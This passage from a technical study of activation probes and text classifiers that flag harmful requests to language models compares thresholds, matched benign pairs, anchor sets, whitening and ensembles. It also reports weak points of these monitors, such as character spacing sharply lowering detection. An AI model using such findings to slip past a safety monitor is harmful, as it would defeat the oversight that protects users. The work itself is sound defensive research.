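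At the original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the benign ones. The Llama probe flagged 69 of the 70 benign requests, so using it was almost the same as flagging every request.

The other cohorts gave similar results. In each one, the probes for Llama and both Mistral models flagged at least 95% of the benign requests. The two Qwen probes flagged fewer, 47% to 77%, but they also missed 7% to 16% of the harmful requests.

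### Results after moving the threshold

Flagging nearly every benign request might only mean that the threshold was too low for this kind of text. To find out, Schwarz kept the probes as they were and chose new thresholds using the labels of the matched pairs. The measure of success was balanced threshold error, the average of the share of harmful requests that the probe misses and the share of benign requests that it flags:

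$$\text{balanced threshold error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - \text{TPR}) + \text{FPR}\big].$$

Flagging everything gives an error of 0.5, and so does flagging nothing. In the example with four scores, the best possible error is 0.25.

Measuring a threshold's error on the same requests used to choose it would understate the error, so Schwarz used cross-validation. The procedure divides the pairs into five groups, keeping both members of each pair together. It finds the threshold with the lowest balanced error on four of the groups, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. The error is then calculated from the combined test decisions.

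The new thresholds gave errors of 0.229 to 0.329, a clear improvement for Llama, whose original threshold had an error of at least 0.49. But even at 0.229, a probe that makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate would miss about 23% of harmful requests and flag about 23% of benign ones.

Overlap between the scores is enough to explain the remaining error. In the statistical model above, the lowest possible balanced error is

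$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

which is about 0.35 for an AUROC of 0.701 and 0.22 for an AUROC of 0.860. The measured errors lie within this range, so a cleverer way of choosing a single threshold would gain little. The original thresholds were in the wrong place, but no threshold on these scores would have worked well.

Balanced error also weights both kinds of mistake equally, while an operator with mostly benign traffic needs a low FPR. An earlier version of the paper reported detection at 1% FPR for three of the models, using different selections of pairs. The probes caught 11% to 30% of the harmful requests in a set of 70 pairs and 7% to 15% in a set of 163. These percentages are rough because, with so few benign requests, a 1% FPR means at most one or two false flags.

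Schwarz uses the name "Entanglement Wall" only for probes that meet several conditions, fixed before the evaluation. The probe must rank well on its original task, with an AUROC whose 95% interval lies above 0.95. On the matched pairs, its AUROC must fall by more than 0.10, its pair ranking must be above 0.50 and its balanced error must be above 0.20, with the whole interval beyond the cut-off in each case. Its error rate at the original threshold must also be unacceptable. Three of the five probes met every condition. The evidence on the other two was mixed, meaning they met neither these conditions nor a corresponding set for a successful probe. The cut-offs are criteria for this study, and nobody has shown that a balanced error of 0.19 would be acceptable in deployment.

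### Other probes and word-based classifiers

The mean-difference probe is crude, so Schwarz trained three alternatives on the same activations from AdvBench and Alpaca requests: a logistic probe, a support vector machine with a radial-basis kernel, and the small neural network with averaged scores mentioned earlier. The support vector machine scores an input by its similarity to particular training examples, and both it and the neural network can draw curved boundaries. All three probes used the same threshold rule, the fifth percentile of the probe's harmful scores.

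Schwarz also trained two classifiers that did not use a language model. One used the frequencies of single words and two-word phrases, and the other the frequencies of three- to five-character sequences. Ranges in the table below span the five models. All results except those in the last column are for the 70 matched pairs.

| Detector | AUROC | Pair ranking | Balanced error, new threshold | Harmful caught, original threshold | Benign flagged, original threshold | XSTest flagged, original threshold |
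| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean-difference probe | 0.701–0.860 | 0.829–0.929 | 0.229–0.329 | 94–100% | 69–99% | 0–1.2% |
| Logistic probe | 0.799–0.893 | 0.943–0.971 | 0.164–0.300 | 43–67% | 1–7% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 0.726–0.803 | 0.900–0.971 | 0.229–0.379 | 20–57% | 1–21% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0.778–0.876 | 0.914–0.971 | 0.179–0.357 | 29–53% | 0–6% | 0% |
| Word frequencies | 0.535 | 0.593 | 0.500 | 73% | 66% | 4.8% |
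| Character sequences | 0.567 | 0.700 | 0.436 | 79% | 80% | 0.8% |

The alternative probes made the opposite mistake, flagging few benign requests but missing between a third and four fifths of the harmful ones. The most useful was probably the logistic probe for Mistral Small 24B, which caught 47 of 70 harmful requests and flagged 5 of 70 benign ones. The support vector machine for Llama missed the most, catching 14 harmful requests and flagging 1 benign one.

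None of this was visible on the original data, where all 20 probes caught between 92% and 98% of the AdvBench requests held out of training. When two classes are far apart, many thresholds between them work equally well on the training data. The matched requests seem to fall in this gap. Most of them scored above the thresholds of the mean-difference probes, while the other probes' thresholds fell among the scores of the harmful requests or above most of them.

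The logistic probes did rank inputs better than the mean-difference probes. With new thresholds, their balanced error was 0.164 for three of the models and 0.186 for a fourth, lower than that of any mean-difference probe. A better fitting method can therefore recover some of the loss without matched training data. The more flexible methods did no better than logistic regression, so the linear boundary was not the main limitation.

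The word-based classifiers failed in the same way as the mean-difference probes. They reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the original task, but dropped almost to chance on the matched pairs and flagged most of the benign requests. Since these classifiers used no activations, the problem cannot lie only in how language models represent harm, and the training data are probably also a cause. But the activation probes ranked the pairs much better than the word-based classifiers, so the activations provided information that word frequencies did not.

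### Why XSTest gave no warning

The mean-difference probes flagged at most 3 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. A developer who relied on that result would have expected very few false alarms, but would have blocked most legitimate requests about dangerous subjects.

Many XSTest prompts use alarming words about an ordinary subject. In the two-number example, they would have a low topic coordinate, so a probe that relies heavily on topic will classify them as benign. But the benign request in a matched pair has a dangerous subject, so its topic coordinate is as high as its harmful partner's.

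The classifier based on character sequences flagged 0.8% of the XSTest prompts but 80% of the benign requests in the pairs. A low FPR on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a probe recognises harmless intent, since a classifier that uses only spelling can achieve one too. The near-perfect AUROCs on the original task add no independent support, because the same 250 prompts served as their benign examples.

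Technical vocabulary may account for some of the difference. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes that monitor streaming text for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They attribute many false alarms to probes relying on a few high-scoring tokens, which leads them to react to sensitive terms in benign contexts. Schwarz's pooling takes the maximum of each coordinate instead of the highest token score, but it can also let a few words dominate.

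Length is another possible cause. The requests in the main cohort have 20 to 38 words, while XSTest prompts are typically short questions. With coordinate-wise maximum pooling, an extra token can raise a coordinate but never lower it, so longer requests tend to have larger pooled values. If the probe gives more weight to coordinates that count towards harm than to those that count against it, the scores of longer requests rise regardless of content. Running the same probes on everyday requests of 20 to 38 words would measure this effect. If it is large, some of the 69% to 99% comes from the pooling rule rather than the shared topic.

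Training on XSTest might not have closed the gap. Tsatsos's probes were trained on it and still flagged 29% to 42% of harmful-sounding benign prompts from another source.

### Training on matched pairs

If the activations did not distinguish harmful from benign requests on the same topic, better training data would not help. Schwarz tested whether they did by training logistic probes, support vector machines and small neural networks directly on the 70 pairs, again using cross-validation that kept each pair together. For the three smaller models, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 and balanced error fell to between 0.036 and 0.114.

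The improvement carried over to other pairs. Without further training or adjustment, the classifiers from the 70-pair cohort reached AUROCs of 0.972 to 0.982 on the 120-pair cohort and 0.930 to 0.973 on the 217-pair cohort.

So the activations contain information that separates these requests, but training on AdvBench and Alpaca does not lead a probe to use it. The two-number example shows why the training data make such a difference. Suppose the harmful training requests average (3, 1) and the benign ones, now on the same topics, average (3, −1). The mean-difference direction becomes

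$$w = (3, 1) - (3, -1) = (0, 2).$$

Because both groups have the same amount of topic, the score depends only on the action coordinate. A threshold of 0 classifies all four requests in the opening table correctly.

It is less certain that the information separating the classes in the real activations concerns harm. A classifier trained on word frequencies and matched labels also reached an AUROC of 0.955, so the wording alone is enough to predict most of the labels. When Schwarz combined activation scores with a text-based predictor, the AUROC changed by −0.002 to −0.005, which is indistinguishable from no change. A generator prompted for a legitimate version of a request may repeat the same phrases, such as references to an authorised investigation. A classifier can learn those phrases, but real users may not write them.

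The earlier version of the paper shows stronger signs of this problem. Classifiers trained on a set of 163 pairs had AUROCs of 0.888 to 0.929 under ordinary cross-validation, but 0.661 to 0.780 when the test pairs came from a generation batch absent from the training data. Text classifiers based on word and character frequencies fell from about 0.85 to between 0.56 and 0.60. The revised study's success across cohorts is more reassuring, but all its cohorts follow the same construction rules.

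The classifiers in the earlier version also flagged 80% to 100% of the safe prompts in XSTest, at thresholds that caught 95% of the harmful requests in the pairs. They may have learned to distinguish requests to analyse something from requests to do something. XSTest questions such as how to kill a process ask how to do something, so a classifier that had learned this distinction would flag them. Matched pairs produced the reverse of the original failure.

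Asking a model directly gives further evidence that the models can tell the requests apart. Schwarz showed Qwen 2.5 32B both requests from each of 151 pairs, in both orders, and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. It chose correctly 98% of the time, while a mean-difference probe on the same model ordered 87% of the pairs correctly. But this test, too, measures only ordering within pairs, and the model might do worse if it had to judge each request alone.

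The same experiment showed that a fixed threshold can fail while the ordering changes much less. Putting a space between every two characters reduced the probe's pair ranking from 0.874 to 0.795, but the share of harmful requests above the threshold fell from 95% to 58%. The model's own choices remained 98% correct. Truncation may explain part of the probe's loss, because the probe used only the first 64 tokens and the spaced requests were longer.

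A probe may be able to use this information without matched pairs. Schwarz obtained better rankings from some probes that were fitted on a larger reference collection, covering 43 categories of request, and corrected for how activations vary within each class.

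## Using several anchor sets to define the concept

A mean-difference probe uses the average activations of one set of harmful requests and one set of benign requests. When all the benign requests are everyday instructions, the probe responds to topic as well as to the requested action. A developer can correct this by adding anchor sets, such as one for each type of harm and one of benign requests on each dangerous topic. The detector can merge the new sets into the existing averages, compare each request with every set separately, or use the sets to estimate how much activations vary within a class.

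The simplest way to use benign requests on dangerous topics is to add them to the benign training examples of one ordinary probe. A more complex arrangement of anchor sets is worthwhile only if it makes fewer errors than that probe.

### Merging same-topic requests into the benign average

In the two-number example, harmful requests average (3, 1), everyday requests average (0, −1), and a benign request on a harmful topic lies at (3, −1). Suppose the benign anchor set now contains equal numbers of the two benign types. Its average moves to (1.5, −1), and the mean-difference direction becomes

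$$w = (3, 1) - (1.5, -1) = (1.5, 2).$$

The benign request on a harmful topic now scores 2.5, below the new midpoint of 3.375, so the probe no longer flags it. But the harmful request on an everyday topic, at (0, 1), scores only 2, so the probe still misses it. Any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the benign request.

If a share $q$ of the benign anchor set is on the harmful topic, the direction is $(3(1-q), 2)$. The benign request on a harmful topic scores below the midpoint once $q$ exceeds one third, but the midpoint classifies all four types of request correctly only when $q$ exceeds about 0.75. A few hard negatives in a large pool of everyday instructions therefore hardly change a mean-difference probe unless they are given a large share of the weight.

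Real activations also have no single coordinate for dangerous topics. If malware and chemistry raise different coordinates, adding benign requests about malware reduces the weight on the malware coordinates but not on the chemistry coordinates. The developer needs benign examples for every topic where the probe should not flag legitimate questions.

### Comparing a request with each anchor set

A nearest-centroid detector keeps the averages separate. With harmful averages $\mu^H_k$ and benign averages $\mu^B_j$, its score is

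$$s(x) = \min_j \lVert x - \mu^B_j \rVert^2 - \min_k \lVert x - \mu^H_k \rVert^2,$$

and it flags a request when the score is positive, which means that the closest average is a harmful one. Some versions use cosines instead of distances.

With one harmful and two benign averages in the two-number example, the detector flags a request only if it is closer to the harmful average than to both benign ones. It is closer to the harmful average than to the same-topic benign one when its action coordinate is above 0. It is closer to the harmful average than to the everyday one when three times its topic coordinate plus twice its action coordinate exceeds 4.5, which is the original probe's rule. Because a request must meet both conditions, adding the same-topic anchor removes the false alarm on the benign request but cannot catch any harmful request that the original probe missed. The harmful request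 on an everyday topic is still closest to the everyday average, and catching it would take another harmful anchor near (0, 1).

Adding a harmful anchor can only enlarge the region that the detector flags, while adding a benign one can only shrink it. If a developer adds an anchor for a new type of harm without a benign anchor on the same topic, the detector will also flag legitimate questions about that topic.

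Schwarz tested a detector of this kind with 215 anchors on the three smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each of 43 request categories has five anchors. These are medoids, which are activations of actual examples chosen to represent their group. The detector monitors the beginning of the model's reply instead of the prompt. At each token, it subtracts the highest similarity to a benign medoid from the highest similarity to a harmful one, then averages these differences over roughly the first sentence.

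On the main cohort of 70 matched pairs, this detector reached AUROCs of 0.882 to 0.948, compared with 0.701 to 0.812 for the mean-difference probes on the same models. At its natural threshold of zero, it caught 90% to 99% of the harmful requests but also flagged 46% to 74% of the benign ones and 63% to 70% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Thresholds chosen on the pairs lowered the balanced error to between 0.093 and 0.229, so zero was a poor threshold for at least some of the models.

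The number of anchors may have contributed to the false alarms. Schwarz's main reference collection has 24 harmful and 19 benign categories. If the medoids are split the same way, there are 120 harmful anchors and 95 benign ones. The highest of 120 similarities tends to exceed the highest of 95 even when an input is unrelated to either group. The comparison with the mean-difference probes is also inexact, because activations from the reply can reflect the model's decision to help or refuse.

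### Correcting for variation within each class

Whitening uses anchor sets differently. It keeps one average per class but gives less weight to directions in which requests of the same class vary a lot. As Llorente-Saguer notes, the mean-difference probe is a special case of the classical formula

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_H - \mu_B),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much the coordinates vary, separately and together, among requests with the same label. When the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each coordinate of the mean difference by its within-class variance.

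In the original two-number example, suppose both coordinates have a variance of 1 within each group. Whitening then leaves the direction at (3, 2). If the topic coordinate's variance within each group is instead 0.25, the direction becomes (12, 2), so whitening makes the probe depend even more on topic. This happens because requests with the same label have nearly the same topic value in these data, which makes topic an excellent predictor of the label.

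Adding the same-topic requests changes this. Half of the benign class now has an average topic of 0 and half has 3, which raises the topic variance within that class from 1 to 3.25. Averaged with the harmful class, where it is still 1, the shared topic variance is 2.125. The action variance remains 1, so the direction is

$$w = \left(\frac{1.5}{2.125}, \frac{2}{1}\right) \approx (0.71, 2).$$

The following table compares this probe with the two other ways of using the same three groups of examples.

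| Request | One benign average | Nearest centroid | Whitened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical harmful request | 6.5 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Everyday request | −2 | −13 | −2 |
| Benign request on a harmful topic | 2.5 | −4 | 0.1 |
| Harmful request on an everyday topic | 2 | −5 | 2 |
| Threshold | 3.375 | 0 | 1.6 |

Only the whitened probe classifies all four correctly. It can do so because topic now varies among requests with the same label, which shows that topic is a poor guide to harm. Whitening cannot separate topic from harm when every harmful request in the reference set is on a dangerous topic and every benign one is on a safe topic.

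A covariance matrix also takes many examples to estimate. For activations of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from fewer examples than coordinates has no inverse. Schwarz therefore first reduced the activations to at most 150 principal components, the directions along which the reference data vary most. This leaves at most 11,325 distinct entries but discards any sign of harm outside those directions.

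Local covariance estimates the variation separately for each request. Schwarz's version finds the 125 most similar harmful examples and the 125 most similar benign ones, then computes a shared covariance from all 250, so that a request about malware is judged mainly against similar requests. If the collection has few benign malware requests, however, the rest of the 125 benign neighbours have to come from other topics. This must happen often with Schwarz's data, because the fitting set averages about 70 examples per category, and 125 neighbours therefore span at least two categories of typical size.

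### Results with 43 categories of reference requests

Schwarz's reference collection contains 4,082 requests, with 3,008 for fitting and 1,074 for validation. Schwarz assigned the final labels by hand, and no second person checked them. The collection has no exact or near-exact duplicates of requests from the matched pairs, AdvBench, Alpaca or XSTest, though it may contain requests with similar meanings.

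On the 70 matched pairs, the whitened probes reached AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 and ranked every pair correctly. With thresholds chosen on the pairs, their balanced errors were 0.071 to 0.093. Local covariance gave AUROCs of 0.943 to 0.964 and balanced errors of 0.107 to 0.136. Neither method used labels from the pairs to fit its scores. Both methods had much lower balanced errors than the mean-difference probes for the same models, which ranged from 0.229 to 0.329.

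Schwarz also set thresholds without using the pairs, at the fifth percentile of the scores for harmful inputs in the validation set, and applied them unchanged to all four cohorts. The ranges below cover the three models, and the balanced errors are calculated from the published counts.

| Cohort | Method | Harmful caught | Benign flagged | Balanced error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 pairs | Whitened | 94–97% | 16–26% | 0.11–0.14 |
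| 70 pairs | Local covariance | 87–94% | 13–16% | 0.09–0.14 |
| 120 pairs | Whitened | 83–88% | 6–13% | 0.11–0.13 |
| 120 pairs | Local covariance | 72–83% | 5–8% | 0.12–0.17 |
| 217 pairs | Whitened | 81–85% | 5–7% | 0.11–0.12 |
| 217 pairs | Local covariance | 56–70% | 5–6% | 0.18–0.25 |
| 43 pairs | Whitened | 81–91% | 9–14% | 0.12–0.14 |
| 43 pairs | Local covariance | 77–79% | 9–12% | 0.15–0.17 |

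On the 70 pairs, the original mean-difference probes for these models flagged 81% to 99% of the benign requests, so 13% to 26% is a substantial improvement. That false positive rate is still far too high for a system that refuses everything it flags.

The whitened probes had almost the same balanced error on every cohort, but their errors on the 70 pairs were mostly flagged benign requests, while their errors on the 217 pairs were mostly missed harmful ones. This would happen if the probes separated the classes about equally well on every cohort but gave somewhat lower scores to all requests in the larger one. Local covariance lost more accuracy, and its Llama version missed 95 of the 217 harmful requests.

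These false alarms could not be predicted from the validation set, where all six detectors flagged the same single benign request out of 479, an FPR of 0.2%. The benign half of the reference collection therefore probably contains few requests as close to harmful ones as those in the matched pairs. Its nineteen categories provide variety, but they do not necessarily include the same-topic benign requests needed in the two-number example.

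The richer anchor sets were introduced along with several other changes, and Schwarz says that the gain cannot be attributed to any one of them. The original probes used raw text, the maximum of each coordinate over the tokens, and 200 fitting examples. The new ones used the chat template, the average over the user's tokens, different layers, a different formula and 15 times as many examples. A test of the anchors alone would fit both a plain mean-difference probe and a whitened one to each anchor set, using the same activations throughout.

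The results may also be somewhat optimistic because Schwarz chose these two methods for the threshold test after seeing how well they ranked the matched pairs. However, the threshold rule was fixed before its results were known.

The best methods in this comparison did not treat the 43 categories as separate anchors. The whitened probe uses two class averages, and the categories matter to it only because they make the examples more varied. Several other methods computed a centroid for each category and described every token by its cosine similarity to each of the 43 centroids. One simple rule checked whether the first eight tokens included matches to both a centroid for the form of a request and a centroid for harmful content. Its AUROC was 0.479 to 0.486, no better than guessing.

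Deleting the main directions of benign variation also failed. Schwarz removed the directions that account for 90% of the squared size of the benign reference activations and trained a logistic probe on what remained. Its AUROC on the pairs ranged from 0.379 to 0.627. So most of the useful difference between harmful and benign requests must overlap with directions that are also prominent among benign requests. Whitening keeps these directions but gives them less weight.

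### Measuring distance from benign examples only

An operator may have many ordinary requests but few reliable examples of harmful ones. A detector built only from benign examples flags anything far from them, in any direction.

In the two-number example, a detector with only the everyday average makes the usual mistake of scoring the benign request on a harmful topic (3 units away) higher than the harmful request on an everyday topic (2 units away). If the reference also includes the average of benign requests on the harmful topic, and the score is the distance to the nearer average, both benign requests score 0 and both harmful ones score 2. The detector then classifies all four correctly without any harmful examples. However, it also flags benign requests on any topic missing from the reference, so it needs even broader benign coverage than a probe trained on both classes.

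Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, built a detector from 200 Alpaca prompts alone. It takes the last-token activation $h$ of each prompt and finds the first principal component $c$, a direction of length 1 along which the 200 activations vary most. The angle between an activation and this direction is

$$\theta(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{h(x) \cdot c}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}\right).$$

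The detector fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ to the 200 angles. Apart from a constant, the score of a new prompt is

$$s(x) = \frac{(\theta(x) - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

so unusually small angles count as much as unusually large ones. This mattered in the experiments. Harmful prompts had larger angles than everyday ones in Qwen3.5-0.8B, about 1.8 radians compared with 1.2, but smaller ones in Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 1.3 compared with 1.8.

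Llorente-Saguer tested three versions of each of two models: the base model, the chat model, and a chat model altered to stop it from refusing. AUROCs for AdvBench against everyday prompts ranged from 0.937 to 0.964. The AUROC for AdvBench against the safe prompts in XSTest, which the paper calls "benign-aggressive", was 1.000 on all six versions.

The harmful requests in AdvBench and the alarming but harmless ones in XSTest differ in more than harm, so separating them perfectly does not show that a detector has solved much of the hard-negative problem. Many XSTest prompts are about ordinary subjects. They also differ from AdvBench prompts in form, which is a particular problem for a detector that uses only the last token. Llorente-Saguer's second paper removes the full stops from AdvBench and reports that XSTest has no final punctuation. The first paper does not mention removing them. If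 they were still there, the detector was comparing the activation of a full stop with that of a word.

Other results in the first paper fit this explanation. In all three versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the separation from XSTest was perfect at every layer, including the earliest, where a model has done little to interpret a request. It was also perfect with the smallest reference sets tested. The angles of the harmful prompts had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for everyday prompts, as one would expect if the harmful prompts all ended in the same token. Llorente-Saguer suspects that AdvBench's uniform phrasing is responsible and calls this the main empirical limitation of the study.

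Benign-only detection did much worse in the second paper, where Llorente-Saguer measured the angle from the average everyday activation. Across 12 models, the AUROC was 0.511 to 0.770, and at 1% FPR the method caught at most 1.2% of harmful requests. The decline cannot be attributed to punctuation alone, because the second paper also used maximum pooling, a different reference direction and a score that treated small and large angles differently. Still, the decline shows that the near-perfect results depended on details of the setup.

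The second paper also gives a more direct reason to doubt that XSTest is a hard test for these probes. Its best linear probes, fitted on labelled AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, separated harmful requests from XSTest more easily than from everyday instructions. Averaged over the 12 models, the AUROCs were:

| Harmful requests | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
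| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

For all three sources of harmful requests, the probes found the XSTest prompts, which were meant to be hard negatives, easier to classify than the negatives meant to be easy. At least for these probes, the XSTest prompts were not close to the concept.

Adding reference directions did not help the benign-only detector. When Llorente-Saguer used two to four principal components instead of one, even the best version had an AUROC 0.033 to 0.063 lower than the one-component version. The extra directions came from the same 200 everyday prompts, so the experiment only tested a more detailed description of one anchor set. Adding a second set, made up of benign requests on dangerous topics, could have a different effect.

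### Harmful subtypes and small anchor sets

Separate anchors for types of harm help to the extent that the types differ from benign requests in different ways. Suppose there are $K$ types, each one unit away from benign requests in a direction perpendicular to all the others. A single mean-difference probe points along the average of these directions, so requests of each type score only $1/\sqrt{K}$ units above benign ones. With 55 types, that is 0.13 units, compared with one unit for a probe fitted to that type alone. If all types differ from benign requests in the same direction, a single probe works as well as separate ones.

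*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 harmfulness subconcepts. The 55 directions largely lay in a subspace of much lower dimension, so many of the probes overlapped. This suggests that a few directions can replace most of the 55, which would help keep a detector small. However, the shared directions may not represent harm alone. Requests about dangerous subjects may have features in common even when the requests are benign, and a probe trained without benign requests on the same topics can use those features.

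Llorente-Saguer found an even simpler structure in AdvBench and Alpaca. He deleted the mean-difference direction from the activations of four small chat models, then fitted a new probe to what was left. With maximum pooling, the AUROC fell from at least 0.98 to an average of 0.598; with the last token of the chat template, it fell to an average of 0.780. Most of the usable signal therefore lay along one direction, so a second probe on the same activations would have added little. The two datasets also differ in topic and style, so the result may not apply to harmful and benign requests matched on both.

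Often the harmful anchor sets are small, because real examples of a rare type of misuse are hard to find, while benign requests are plentiful. Extra benign examples can only partly make up for this. With $n_H$ harmful and $n_B$ benign examples and the same variation in both classes, the expected squared error of the estimated mean difference is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_H} + \frac{1}{n_B}.$$

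With 10 examples of each, this is 0.2. Raising the number of benign examples to 10,000 lowers it only to about 0.1, because the harmful average is still uncertain. Which benign examples are used can matter more than how many, because using same-topic requests changes the direction that the estimate approaches as examples are added. Extra benign examples also help with whitening if both classes vary in similar ways, because most of the data used to estimate the covariance can then be benign.

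The harmful set may not need to be very large. On the 12 models in Llorente-Saguer's second paper, mean-difference probes stopped improving at about 50 examples per class. A probe optimised to rank harmful examples above benign ones was still improving at 100, where it caught 9 percentage points more harmful requests at 1% FPR. But all the fitting examples came from AdvBench and Alpaca, and a developer who wants to cover dozens of types of harm would presumably need more.

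### One probe trained on hard negatives

A single probe trained on hard negatives has so far done at least as well as the anchor methods. Schwarz's logistic probes, trained on matched pairs, had balanced errors of 0.036 to 0.086 on the main cohort. The whitened probes had lower AUROCs on all three models. Their errors were higher for Llama and Mistral and about the same for Qwen. Each logistic probe was trained on only about 112 requests, compared with 3,008 for the whitened probes.

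The comparison gives the logistic probes an advantage, because only they could learn phrases typical of the procedure that generated the pairs. An operator who cannot obtain matched pairs may find it easier to assemble a varied reference collection.

Another of Schwarz's methods is a closer test because it also trained on the matched pairs. It represents each token by its similarity to the 43 category centroids and feeds the resulting sequence to a small recurrent neural network. Its AUROC was 0.954 to 0.969 and its balanced error was 0.093 to 0.129, worse than a logistic probe on the raw activation of the last user token at the same layer. Shuffling the tokens changed the AUROC by at most 0.024, so the network gained little from their order. Describing a request by its similarity to 43 anchors seems to have discarded information that the logistic probe could use.

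Separate anchors have a clear theoretical advantage only when no single linear boundary works. Suppose that harmful requests lie at (3, 1) and benign ones at (3, −1) on one topic, while on another, harmful requests lie at (−3, −1) and benign ones at (−3, 1). The harmful and benign averages are then both (0, 0), so a mean-difference probe has no direction, and no straight line separates the classes. A nearest-centroid detector with an anchor at each of these four points classifies every request correctly.

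In Schwarz's matched pairs, the difference between harmful and benign requests shows no sign of reversing from topic to topic. If it had reversed, classifiers with curved boundaries should have outperformed logistic regression, but support vector machines and small neural networks trained on the pairs did no better.

The ten methods in Schwarz's comparison do not include a plain logistic probe trained on the same 3,008 reference requests and the same averaged activations as the whitened probes. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether whitening adds anything to ordinary training on varied data. A fuller test would add benign requests on each harmful topic, give every method the same examples, and leave whole topics out of training. If separate anchors are useful, probes that use them should produce fewer false alarms than the logistic probe at the same TPR, including on the topics left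 out.

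## Combining the scores of several probes

A developer who lacks the hard negatives to train one good probe might combine several imperfect ones. Combining them can remove a false alarm on a benign request only if some of the probes score that request correctly, so the benefit depends on whether the probes make the same mistakes.

### Combination rules

Suppose $M$ probes give a request the scores $s_1, \dots, s_M$. The simplest ensemble compares their average, $\bar s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i$, with a threshold. Different probes can produce scores on very different scales, in which case the probe with the widest range dominates the average. To prevent this, the developer should first standardise each probe's scores by subtracting their mean on some reference data and dividing by their standard deviation.

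Other rules count how many probes flag a request. Under "all must fire", the ensemble flags the request only if every probe does. Under "any may fire", one probe is enough, and a majority vote requires more than half. If all the probes use the same threshold, "any may fire" gives the same result as applying that threshold to the maximum score, and "all must fire" gives the same result as applying it to the minimum.

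A learned combination fits weights to labelled examples, for instance by logistic regression on the scores:

$$p = \sigma(a_1 s_1 + \dots + a_M s_M + c).$$

Averaging the scores of linear probes that read the same activation $x$ produces another linear probe. The average of $w_1 \cdot x, \dots, w_M \cdot x$ is $\bar w \cdot x$, where $\bar w$ is the average of the weight vectors. Averaging may make the weights less noisy than those of the individual probes, but it cannot produce a curved decision boundary.

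### Three probes with independent errors

Suppose three probes each catch 90% of harmful requests and flag 30% of hard negatives. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that among requests with the same label, knowing one probe's decision does not help predict another's. All three then flag a harmful request with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and a hard negative with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$. The probabilities for the other rules can be calculated in the same way.

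| Rule | Harmful requests caught | Hard negatives flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One probe | 90% | 30% |
| All must fire | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| Majority vote | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| Any may fire | 99.9% | 65.7% |

Only the majority vote improves both rates. "All must fire" misses more harmful requests, but it is still much better than raising the threshold of one probe. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread in both classes, a single probe restricted to an FPR of 2.7% catches 45% of harmful requests, while "all must fire" catches 73%. Averaging the three scores catches 89% at the same FPR, because it uses how high each score is and not just whether it exceeds a threshold.

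If the three probes make exactly the same errors, these gains disappear, and every rule gives a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%.

Partly shared errors can be almost as damaging. Suppose all three probes always flag the same fifth of the hard negatives, and each independently flags 12.5% of the rest. Each probe then has an FPR of 30%. But the "all must fire" rule flags 20.2% of hard negatives, instead of the 2.7% it would flag if their errors were independent, and adding more probes can never bring this below 20%.

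### How correlation limits an average

The same limit applies to averaged scores. Suppose that on hard negatives each probe's score has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two probes' scores have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average contains $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{M^2}\big[M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2\big] = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

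Averaging three probes cuts the variance by two-thirds if their scores are independent, but by only 13% if the scores have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, no number of probes can cut the variance by more than 20%. If scores on harmful requests have the same correlation, the average of the three probes in the example catches 51% of those requests at an FPR of 2.7%, up from 45% for one probe. An unlimited number of such probes would catch 54%.

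The formula describes only the spread of the scores around their mean. If a dangerous topic raises every probe's score on hard negatives by $\delta$, it also raises the average score by $\delta$, regardless of $M$. Averaging can then increase false positives. Suppose hard negatives score on average one standard deviation above the threshold, so that one probe flags 84% of them. Averaging nine independent probes divides the standard deviation by three, which puts the mean three standard deviations above the threshold, and the ensemble flags 99.9%. Voting can also increase false positives. If three independent probes each flag 80% of hard negatives, a majority vote flags 89.6%. Schwarz's mean-difference probes flagged 69% to 99% of the benign requests in matched pairs, so combining them could have the same effect.

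Moving the threshold would correct a shift that is the same for every topic, but topics differ. In the statistical model of matched pairs described earlier, the topic effect has standard deviation $\sigma_t$ and each request also varies separately with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If all $M$ probes share the topic effect but their remaining variation is independent, the average has

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2/M)}}\right).$$

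As $M$ grows, pair ranking approaches 1, but the AUROC approaches only $\Phi(d/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_t))$. Schwarz's Llama probe has a pair ranking of 0.829 and an AUROC of 0.701, which puts this limit at about 0.74. The Qwen 2.5 32B probe has a smaller topic effect relative to the other variation, so averaging could raise its AUROC from 0.860 to about 0.94. Both limits are optimistic, because probes that read the same activations probably share much of the other variation as well as the topic effect.

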